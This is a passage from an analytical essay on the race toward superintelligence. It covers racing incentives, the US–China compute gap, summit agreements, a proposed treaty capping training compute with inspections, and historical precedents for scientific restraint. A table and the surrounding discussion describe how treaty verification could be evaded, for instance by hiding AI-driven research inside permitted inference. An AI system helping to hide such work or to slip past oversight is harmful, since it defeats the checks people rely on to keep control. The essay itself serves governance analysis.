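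A more serious problem is that governments act on what they believe the risks are. A president who thinks engineers will solve the control problem will value racing alone at 5, even if its true value is 3. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, and that even people trying to be responsible will probably disagree about what is safe. Katzke and Futerman assume well-informed governments, so much of the remaining work is persuading governments of the danger.

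Distrust could also keep the race going. Katzke and Futerman reply that the worse racing is, the less confident each side has to be that the other will cooperate. If racing alone had a payoff of only 1, the formula above would put the threshold at 25%. Whether governments could be even that confident depends on how well they can check on each other.

### A crowd on thin ice

The researcher Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that an arms race is the wrong comparison for AI, because one side can win an arms race, but in an AI race "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Grace compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first, more carefully than Bob.

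Suppose each sprinter has an independent 10% chance of breaking the ice. If a second person joins Bob, the crowd's risk rises from 10% to 19%, so "Bob was going to do it anyway" is a poor excuse.

This excuse is stronger if the two risks are linked. If every developer's method had the same hidden flaw, the ice would either hold both sprinters or break even if Bob ran alone, so the second sprinter would add no danger. The second sprinter could even reduce the danger by arriving first, but only if that made Bob stop. Someone who wants to race for safety's sake therefore has to explain how winning would stop the others.

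In Grace's analogy, the riches are also still there for people who walk. If the first to arrive could claim them all, people would be much more tempted to run. Grace acknowledges that the real game depends on how bad it is to come second, how much safer a slower pace would be, and how others respond. The analogy is most useful as a warning against assuming answers to these questions that would make the situation an arms race.

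### How close China is

The United States risks less by waiting if it has a long lead, and its lead in computing power is very long. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and will probably stay far behind until at least 2028.

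The national figures are consistent with the comparison of the two sites, which could mislead on its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10% in China. According to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and American export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. China has also relied on smuggled chips, which made up about a third of its computing power through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

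China looks much closer in total data-centre power, with 24 gigawatts to America's 56, but these figures include data centres not used for AI. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap. Plentiful power makes inefficient chips less of a handicap, but China still has to make or buy enough chips.

Chinese models are better than this gap in computing power would suggest. Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier of the global model race". This may be partly due to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

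How much distillation helps Chinese developers is disputed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 model often identifies itself as ChatGPT, but it could have learned this from ChatGPT output on the public internet. They also describe copying in the other direction, noting that Meta's engineers reportedly worked to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

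If the US official is right, the case for racing is weaker. Chinese companies that depend on American models would slow down when those models stopped improving, so an American pause would also slow Chinese development. Distillation might help these companies catch up with a paused leader, but it would help them less in overtaking it. If Chinese developers depend mainly on their own research, they could keep advancing and overtake the American companies.

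The closest rivals of the leading American AI companies are mostly each other. Arbel and Tokson describe companies changing places at the top of the rankings every month. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader has reason to cut back on safety when its rivals are close behind. Congress could bind all the American companies with a single law.

### Telling which game it is

A company's public support for slowing down is weak evidence about whether the race leaves it a choice. Berkowitz reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down. It would even support a law that bound everyone, since its payoff would be 4 instead of 1. Sincere campaigning for such a law would show only that the company didn't prefer the race to a general slowdown.

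A company's behavior is more informative when it expects its rivals to wait and nothing forces it to do the same. It would wait too if the race were an assurance game, but would try to get ahead if it were a prisoner's dilemma. The nearest case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic paused some training, but Anthropic had its own safety problems to deal with. For a clearer test, several companies could each promise a short slowdown on condition that the others joined, and outsiders could then check who kept the promise.

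Whether companies have a choice may depend on how long a delay lasts. A company might willingly join its rivals in a two-month delay but abandon a two-year one, when it would gain more by finishing alone. Amodei's support for a slower pace and opposition to a full pause fit this pattern. Compliance with a short slowdown therefore wouldn't prove that companies would comply with a long one.

Whether governments have a choice about racing depends on what each would do if the other credibly offered to stop. If China made such an offer and the United States refused it, American officials could no longer blame Chinese racing for their own. An American offer would test China in the same way, and China's response would reveal more about its intentions than years of argument.

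Trust is enough only if both players see the game as an assurance game. If one of them values racing alone at 5, it will race, and the other does better by racing too, even if it would much rather wait. A single determined racer with enough chips could therefore keep everyone else in the race, unless the others could slow it down or were far enough ahead to wait anyway.

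## Whether states could agree to wait and check one another

Even if every government would rather wait than race, each still needs to know that the others are waiting. The United States and China have begun official talks about the risks of AI, but neither has promised to slow down. The most detailed plan for a halt comes from researchers who concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

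### The heads of government's call

On September 21, 2026, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland and Norway led the effort, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The 22 signatures come from the president of the European Commission and from leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Türkiye.

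The call makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has the expertise to assess AI.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

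None of this would pause anything. The first request is for mandatory testing, but it is addressed to companies, and only governments can make testing mandatory.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The leading developers are American and Chinese, so the signatories can't order them to stop. But the signatories can shut the developers out of their markets, and Aguirre wants every country to do this to any company that fails basic safety requirements. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

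### What the United States and China wrote down

President Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments published the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which lists AI seventh. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

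*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side. They are almost the same, but the American text has "SI" where the Chinese text has "AI". The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", its term for all AI.

Neither text limits what either country may build. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is also unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts quoted by CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the summit was useful because its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

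### What they said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi asked that the two countries coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes reports in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it.

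Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. In one, people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. Only the second would allow an AI system to choose targets in a minor skirmish without human involvement.

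Neither the United States nor China has explained how their agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be hard to check, because an attack that an officer approved looks the same from outside as one that software ordered. The agreement covers only the use of AI in war, so both countries could keep it and still race to superintelligence.

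### The House of Lords debates a moratorium

Members of Britain's House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, had already discussed a complete halt. On January 29, 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He argued that no country, including the United States and China, has an interest in losing control of its military systems or infrastructure. He said states had agreed on treaties in equally turbulent times and gave the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example.

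Several peers agreed with Hunt, but others had doubts:

- Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under Trump and would probably obstruct others.
- Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce one. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on legally requiring companies to open their models to safety tests.
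- Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence in secret while the West held back. Nuclear weapons need large, visible facilities and had spread anyway, he said, and AI was much easier to hide.

Markham was attacking a one-sided moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed. He also exaggerated how easy it is to hide frontier AI, since training a leading model still takes thousands of specialised chips. But his objection will be stronger if training becomes cheap.

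The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not promise to seek a moratorium. She said the government regulates most AI where people use it, and that its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She thought Britain would be safest if it led in developing and deploying AI, which is close to the American case for racing. That argument is weaker for Britain, because it has no company that could win such a race by itself.

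### A treaty to prohibit superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues try to show how states could enforce a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They published the plan in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

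The United States and China would lead a coalition that would grow to include as many countries as possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably reach the current frontier in a couple of years.

The treaty limits the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. American state laws start to apply at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's upper limit. Training DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally train another model like it. People could keep using existing models,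 and developers could still make safe, specialised systems, such as ones for self-driving cars.

The treaty also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing power.

The ban would last until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. One requirement for lifting it might be a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

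### Counting the chips

Verification starts with finding the chips. The coalition would track new chips through sales by the few companies that make them. Governments would find existing chips by combining mandatory reports with intelligence work, electricity records, whistleblower tips and challenge inspections, which let inspectors demand to see a suspicious site. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

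Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, all 16 together would reach the prohibited level in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

which is about two years. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week. So a small hidden cluster could easily do work that needs approval, but it would take a long time to train a prohibited model.

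Inspectors inside the monitored facilities would have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one (inference). At first this would probably require continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do part of the job, but engineers still have to develop them.

If inspectors or spies found a violation, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. It could then use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or an airstrike. Countries would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them just for staying outside the treaty.

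### What inspectors could miss

| Possible violation | What might reveal it | How it might escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| A secret large data centre | Electricity use, intelligence work, challenge inspections | It could pass for an ordinary data centre |
| Undeclared new chips | Manufacturers' sales records | Smuggling |
| Illegal training on declared chips | Inspectors on site | Operators could disguise training as permitted work |
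| Research into better algorithms | Interviews with researchers, whistleblowers | It needs few people and little equipment |
| AI doing AI research inside a company | Records of what the model was working on | It looks like ordinary use of an existing model |

Large data centres are the easiest to find. Outside researchers have already estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia without a treaty's help. Chip sales are harder to track than the small number of manufacturers suggests, because smugglers have brought many chips into China despite American export controls. A treaty with China's cooperation should make tracking easier, but foreign governments wouldn't know where many existing chips were when it began.

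To enforce the research ban, Scher and colleagues would rely on the small number of people who can do the banned research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and protect those who reported violations. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest illegal research.

Recursive self-improvement would undermine these checks. If AI did most of the research, a secret project would need fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. The AI would do this research through inference, which the treaty permits. Even an inspector who could perfectly distinguish inference from training would not know whether a model was answering customers or designing its successor.

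The treaty Scher and colleagues proposed concentrates on training, but they wrote that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. They thought the treaty would work if states adopted it at once. But Dario Amodei says AI already speeds up AI development considerably, so a treaty signed now would probably need those measures from the start.

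### Why a fixed limit weakens

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a run at the treaty's limit would therefore produce a model as capable as one that takes

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

operations today. This reaches 10²⁶ when 3ᵗ = 100, or after about 4.2 years. The 16-chip rule would weaken even sooner, because a single H100 could do the work of today's 16 after about two and a half years. If AI's help raised the yearly improvement to a factor of ten, the 4.2 years would shrink to two.

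Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. After another jump like that, inspectors could be watching for clusters much larger than developers would need.

The coalition could keep lowering the limit, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. The research ban is supposed to prevent this, so in the long run the treaty depends on the rule that inspectors would find hardest to check. Even if some researchers worked in secret, the ban would slow them because they couldn't publish their results or recruit openly, but it would only delay the problem.

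### Three doubts about a treaty

The first doubt is that somebody would cheat. A treaty only needs to catch violations that could lead to superintelligence, and early enough to stop them. A secret project with 20 chips would matter much less than one with 20,000. Scher and colleagues admit, though, that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

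A country could also leave the treaty openly and restart its data centres. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay a restart by a decade or more, but the world would also lose most of its current AI. Scher and colleagues propose keeping the chips as a compromise, so the coalition would have to react quickly if a country left.

The second doubt is that the United States isn't interested. Trump has repeatedly rejected international control of AI, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, but this administration has given little reason to hope so. Their better reply is that countries could begin with easier steps that build confidence. The September dialogue and incident channel could be such steps, especially if the two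 countries used the channel to report real accidents.

China's interest is uncertain too. Xi has asked for AI to stay under human control, but he risks little by asking while Trump refuses to discuss limits. China didn't sign the call from heads of government either.

The third doubt is that a treaty would freeze one side's advantage. Americans could object that they would give up their lead in developing new models, a drawback that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. China could object that the United States would keep most of the world's AI chips and could keep running its existing models on them. Many in China are already suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and predicted tighter controls on China. The Commerce Department did tighten its chip restrictions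 three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

Both objections have some force, but an agreement that is worse than winning could still be better than a race that ends in disaster. The coalition's export controls would also apply mainly to countries outside the treaty, so China might get chips more easily by joining, provided the United States was willing to sell them.

### Whether governments can consent for everyone

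A treaty to wait needs less consent than a decision to build superintelligence, because waiting doesn't expose anyone to the danger of losing control of it. But the treaty still burdens people who never agreed to it. Patients might miss a cure, and countries that refused to sign could face sanctions. Without their consent, the countries that signed would have to justify the treaty to them by arguing that anyone who built superintelligence would endanger everyone else.

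Ending the halt would be harder to justify. Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge of the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, because a small body can respond quickly. If those two governments decided that superintelligence was safe to build, people in India or Nigeria would share the risk but have no representative on the council.

China's signature also wouldn't show that Chinese people had consented. Under international law, a government can bind its country even if it wasn't elected, so other states could hold China to its promise. But Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out or campaign freely against a treaty, whereas American voters could at least elect a president who would withdraw.

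The 20 countries whose heads of government made the call have only about 6% of the world's population, and not all of them are democracies. The kind of UN institution they suggest could represent far more people, but some of its members would also be unelected governments. A treaty to wait would leave time to work on that problem. If the United States and China instead agreed to build superintelligence together, they would put everyone at risk before most people had any say.

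## What earlier technologies show about restraint and consent

The history of holding back useful technologies is mixed, although many people who doubt that anyone will hold AI back say nobody has ever held back anything so useful. American scientists built the atomic bomb in secret, but biologists postponed some of their own genetic experiments, and Austrian voters refused to switch on a finished nuclear power station.

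Restraint and consent don't always go together. A few experts can hold a technology back without asking anyone else, and a public that gets to decide may well approve it.

### The atomic bomb

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. Each fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the scientific director of the bomb project, took a train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. The two concluded that they needed more experiments, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024).

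Air can burn in this way only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation carries it away. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, which heats the gas around them. But hot electrons give off X-rays, which pass through the air and carry some of the energy away. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a secret report and found that the losses were always greater, even if nitrogen fused very readily.

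They wrote that report in 1946, however, the year after the first nuclear test, so nobody running the test could have ignored its closing remark that further work was "highly desirable". In July 1945 the physicists had estimates by Hans Bethe, the head of the project's theory division, that a runaway reaction was very unlikely, but they had no measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses. Scientists at Oak Ridge made those measurements in the 1950s and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed. For security reasons, nobody had told the experimenters directly why the figures mattered.

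Bethe was right. The physicists knew which two quantities to compare and could choose pessimistic values for both, but nobody has a similar calculation for whether people would keep control of a superintelligence.

The physicists were right, but that also left open who should have checked their argument. Before an underwater test in 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned how little evidence there had been.

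Some of the project's scientists wanted more people to have a say in how the government used the bomb. In *The Franck Report* (June 1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote that they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They proposed demonstrating the bomb in the desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. The United States could then use it against Japan if those nations and the American public approved.

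Franck and colleagues also predicted an arms race. They thought secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, perhaps three or four, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

Yet they wrote, "If this race is inevitable, we have all reason to delay its beginning." Using the bomb would prove to every rival that it worked, whereas by keeping quiet the United States could build up its stockpile while the others were still guessing. OpenAI may have given its competitors similar proof when it released its first reasoning model. Someone who believes that the AI race is inevitable could therefore still want the leader to delay.

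A Science Panel of four senior physicists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, disagreed with Franck's group. They told the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. This lack of special competence was a good reason to let other people decide, but the decision stayed with a few officials.

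On July 17, 1945, the day after the first atomic bomb test, Leo Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory sent *A Petition to the President of the United States*. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed peace terms and still refused to surrender. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Officials later made lists that classified the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and gave the dates when many had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

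The Manhattan Project scientists had hurried because they feared a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb program, but the others carried on, even after Germany surrendered. A project started out of fear of a rival can continue after the rival stops, so American AI companies wouldn't necessarily stop if China did.

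Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use the atomic bomb against a third country without the other's consent, and Britain consented in July 1945. But Britain was a partner in the project, while American voters and most of Congress didn't know the bomb existed. Officials could at least say that they had to keep it secret in wartime. Companies that announce their plans for superintelligence can't use that excuse for not asking the public.

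### Biologists pause their own research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from a monkey virus with bacterial genes. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

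In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack called Berg to object. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Pollack also reportedly complained in a lecture that no one should do "the first, most messy experiments in secret" and then present everyone else with the result. Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and postponed that part of the work.

In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria or to the DNA of other viruses. Scientists stopped voluntarily, without waiting for a law or for proof that the work was dangerous.

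In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. Berg settled the invitation list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, reminded the participants that if they couldn't agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* concluded that most of the research should go ahead with safeguards. It sorted experiments into four levels of risk, with precautions for each. The lowest level required only ordinary good practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. The highest required airlocks, showers and treatment of the air and waste leaving the laboratory. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria and viruses that would struggle to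 multiply outside the laboratory.

Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The participants wanted the standards to be strict at first and scientists to revise them as they learned more.

Like this scheme, AI companies' safety frameworks tie stronger safeguards to higher levels of danger. But AI developers have no equivalent of a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory.

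Asilomar was an impressive but private act of restraint by people who could have raced each other to publish. *Scientific slop* describes the conference as a rhetorical success and a substantive failure, with ethicists and the public at the margins. It also says that scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade as competition grew. Competition may not fully explain this, since years of experiments had passed without the feared disasters, and the participants had always planned to relax rules that proved unnecessary.

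The guest list at Asilomar affected what the scientists discussed. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, argues that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, would have helped the others understand that threat had he attended. The Soviet Union was then secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering, and Asilomar's rules did nothing to restrain it.

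### Cambridge residents judge the research

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. P3 was the second-highest of four containment levels in the National Institutes of Health guidelines. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how the university advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper. The notice never mentioned recombinant DNA, and few people came.

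Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan from a newspaper story in June 1976 and held hearings. The city had no special authority over biology, but it could prevent anything likely to injure public health. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also created a review board to study the danger.

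James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the members and explained his reasoning in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of supporters and opponents because he expected each side to spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the scientists disagreed and he thought few who knew the subject would have an open mind. Instead he appointed residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nurse and an infectious disease doctor. They could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports.

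The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Its members ran the proceedings like a trial and required proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". They unanimously agreed to let the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research argued more smoothly. Smooth argument can mislead any lay jury, but the existing data also supported these scientists.

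On February 7, 1977, the council made nearly all of the board's recommendations law by nine votes to none, with even Vellucci in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 experiments to use specially weakened bacteria or other approved hosts. Laboratories had to try to detect whether the organisms had survived in their workers' intestines, and to report unusual illnesses to the city. Each university safety committee needed a member from the community. The ordinance banned experiments too dangerous for these precautions.

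A city committee would review every proposed project and visit the laboratories. Violators faced a fine of only $200 a day, but the health commissioner could also close a laboratory. New York's registration office for AI developers has no such power.

This was public authorisation by people who could have refused. It delayed the scientists by about seven months, several times the wait that Amodei's proposed law would impose on AI developers.

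The board also shows that residents who aren't scientists can judge a scientific dispute if they have time, access to both sides and no stake in the result. Its members wrote that because their membership was broad, the familiar worry that researchers or their funding would leave never became an issue.

Local rules on recombinant DNA clearly didn't drive the biotechnology industry away from Boston in the long run. About ninety communities in the area had adopted such rules by 2024, and Scheffler calls the region's cluster of biotechnology firms the densest in the world. Scheffler argues that companies valued the rules because a firm that followed them was less likely to face a sudden public revolt. Harvard and MIT must also have attracted companies, so the rules don't deserve all the credit.

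They didn't prevent every accident either. In 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge. Biogen said the organism was not dangerous, but its president still had to take samples from nearby sewers and answer questions from the city.

City permission became routine in Cambridge, where the 2009 procedures of the city's Biosafety Committee required anyone who wanted to use recombinant DNA to get a permit first.

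The consent argument still demands much more than one city's permission. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, said during the dispute that "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world," but nobody asked the rest of the world. The board also left aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering, because the council had asked it only about public health. And scientists could look elsewhere for a laboratory to do experiments that Cambridge banned.

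### Austria votes on a finished reactor

Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf and then asked its citizens whether to switch it on. On November 5, 1978, they voted no by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes among about 3.2 million. The station never ran, and parliament prohibited nuclear power stations unless voters approved them in a referendum.

Austrians voted against a nuclear power station after paying for it, which suggests that a country can still reject a project after investing heavily in it. The result is less clearly a judgment on nuclear safety, because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported the station and had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave some of his opponents another reason to vote no.

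Refusing was also fairly easy for Austria, because it could get electricity in other ways and no neighbour would gain power over it by running reactors. But the vote did not protect Austrians from other countries' reactors, and fallout from Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, reached them in 1986. A country that refused to build superintelligence would be similarly unprotected if another country built one and lost control of it.

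### Editing the genes of future children

An international summit on human gene editing, held in Washington in December 2015, set conditions much like those in the Statement on Superintelligence. Its organisers, from the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China, considered changes to embryos, eggs or sperm that a child would pass on to later generations. They wrote that it would be irresponsible to use such changes in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They did not object to laboratory research as long as it didn't lead to a pregnancy.

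Like the Statement, the summit's conditions left open how to measure public agreement. They also named no one to declare that it existed, and the organisers had no power to enforce the conditions. In 2017 a committee of the American academies proposed strict criteria for allowing clinical trials. It asked for continuing public involvement but, unlike the summit, didn't make broad consensus a condition.

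In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The consent form given to the parents described the work as an AIDS vaccine project. A Chinese court found that He and his colleagues had forged ethical review documents. In December 2019, after a third gene-edited child had been born, it sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

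He Jiankui's experiment shows that a norm without inspections can't stop a determined person. The norm remained in place, though. Scientists around the world condemned him, and the next international summit on the subject, in 2023, still called heritable human genome editing unacceptable for the time being.

The norm against creating gene-edited children could survive because each breach affects one family. The birth of three edited children doesn't make it easier to edit other children or harmful to leave them unedited. A single breach of the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence might affect everyone, so supporters would need a way to catch it beforehand rather than rely on punishment afterward, such as He Jiankui's prison sentence.

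Doctors also had the alternative of treating people by editing cells that patients don't pass on to their children. Regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to maintain if narrower AI could provide many of the same benefits.

### A balloon over northern Sweden

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Scientists at Harvard planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon about 20 kilometres up would release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust and measure how it behaved. The first flight, planned for 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would test the equipment and release nothing.

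The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and Russia, and Swedish environmental groups objected that the technology could have catastrophic effects and give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. They also complained that the project had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami or the Swedish public. Harvard's outside advisory committee recommended waiting, the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, and Harvard gave up the project in 2024.

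The council had no legal veto. It succeeded because the people running the project were willing to listen and nobody stood to lose a war or a market by waiting. The flight itself was harmless, so the objection was to where the research might lead. People who want permission to be required before AI begins to improve itself argue similarly that a single training run may be safe even if the research it advances is dangerous.

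Stopping a harmless test also meant that researchers lost a chance to learn whether the technology would be dangerous, much as safety researchers would lose a chance to study better models if AI development paused. Less careful people may not wait. In 2022 an American entrepreneur released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico without asking the government, which responded by announcing a ban.

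### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and organisms use mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and many of the viruses and predators that limit the growth of ordinary bacterial populations might be unable to attack it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Several of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They thought the first mirror bacterium was at least ten years away.

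This kind of restraint is the easiest, because no company sells mirror bacteria and chemists can still make mirror-image molecules for medicines. The scientists acted before anyone had much to lose by stopping, and that moment has already passed for frontier AI. Like Berg's committee, they were experts warning the public, and nobody voted. Restraint will be harder once someone can make the organism.

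### The cases side by side

| Case | Military value | Cost | Ease of detection | Who had a say | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Very high | Very high | Huge factories, but wartime secrecy hid their purpose | US officials, the President and Britain | Built and used |
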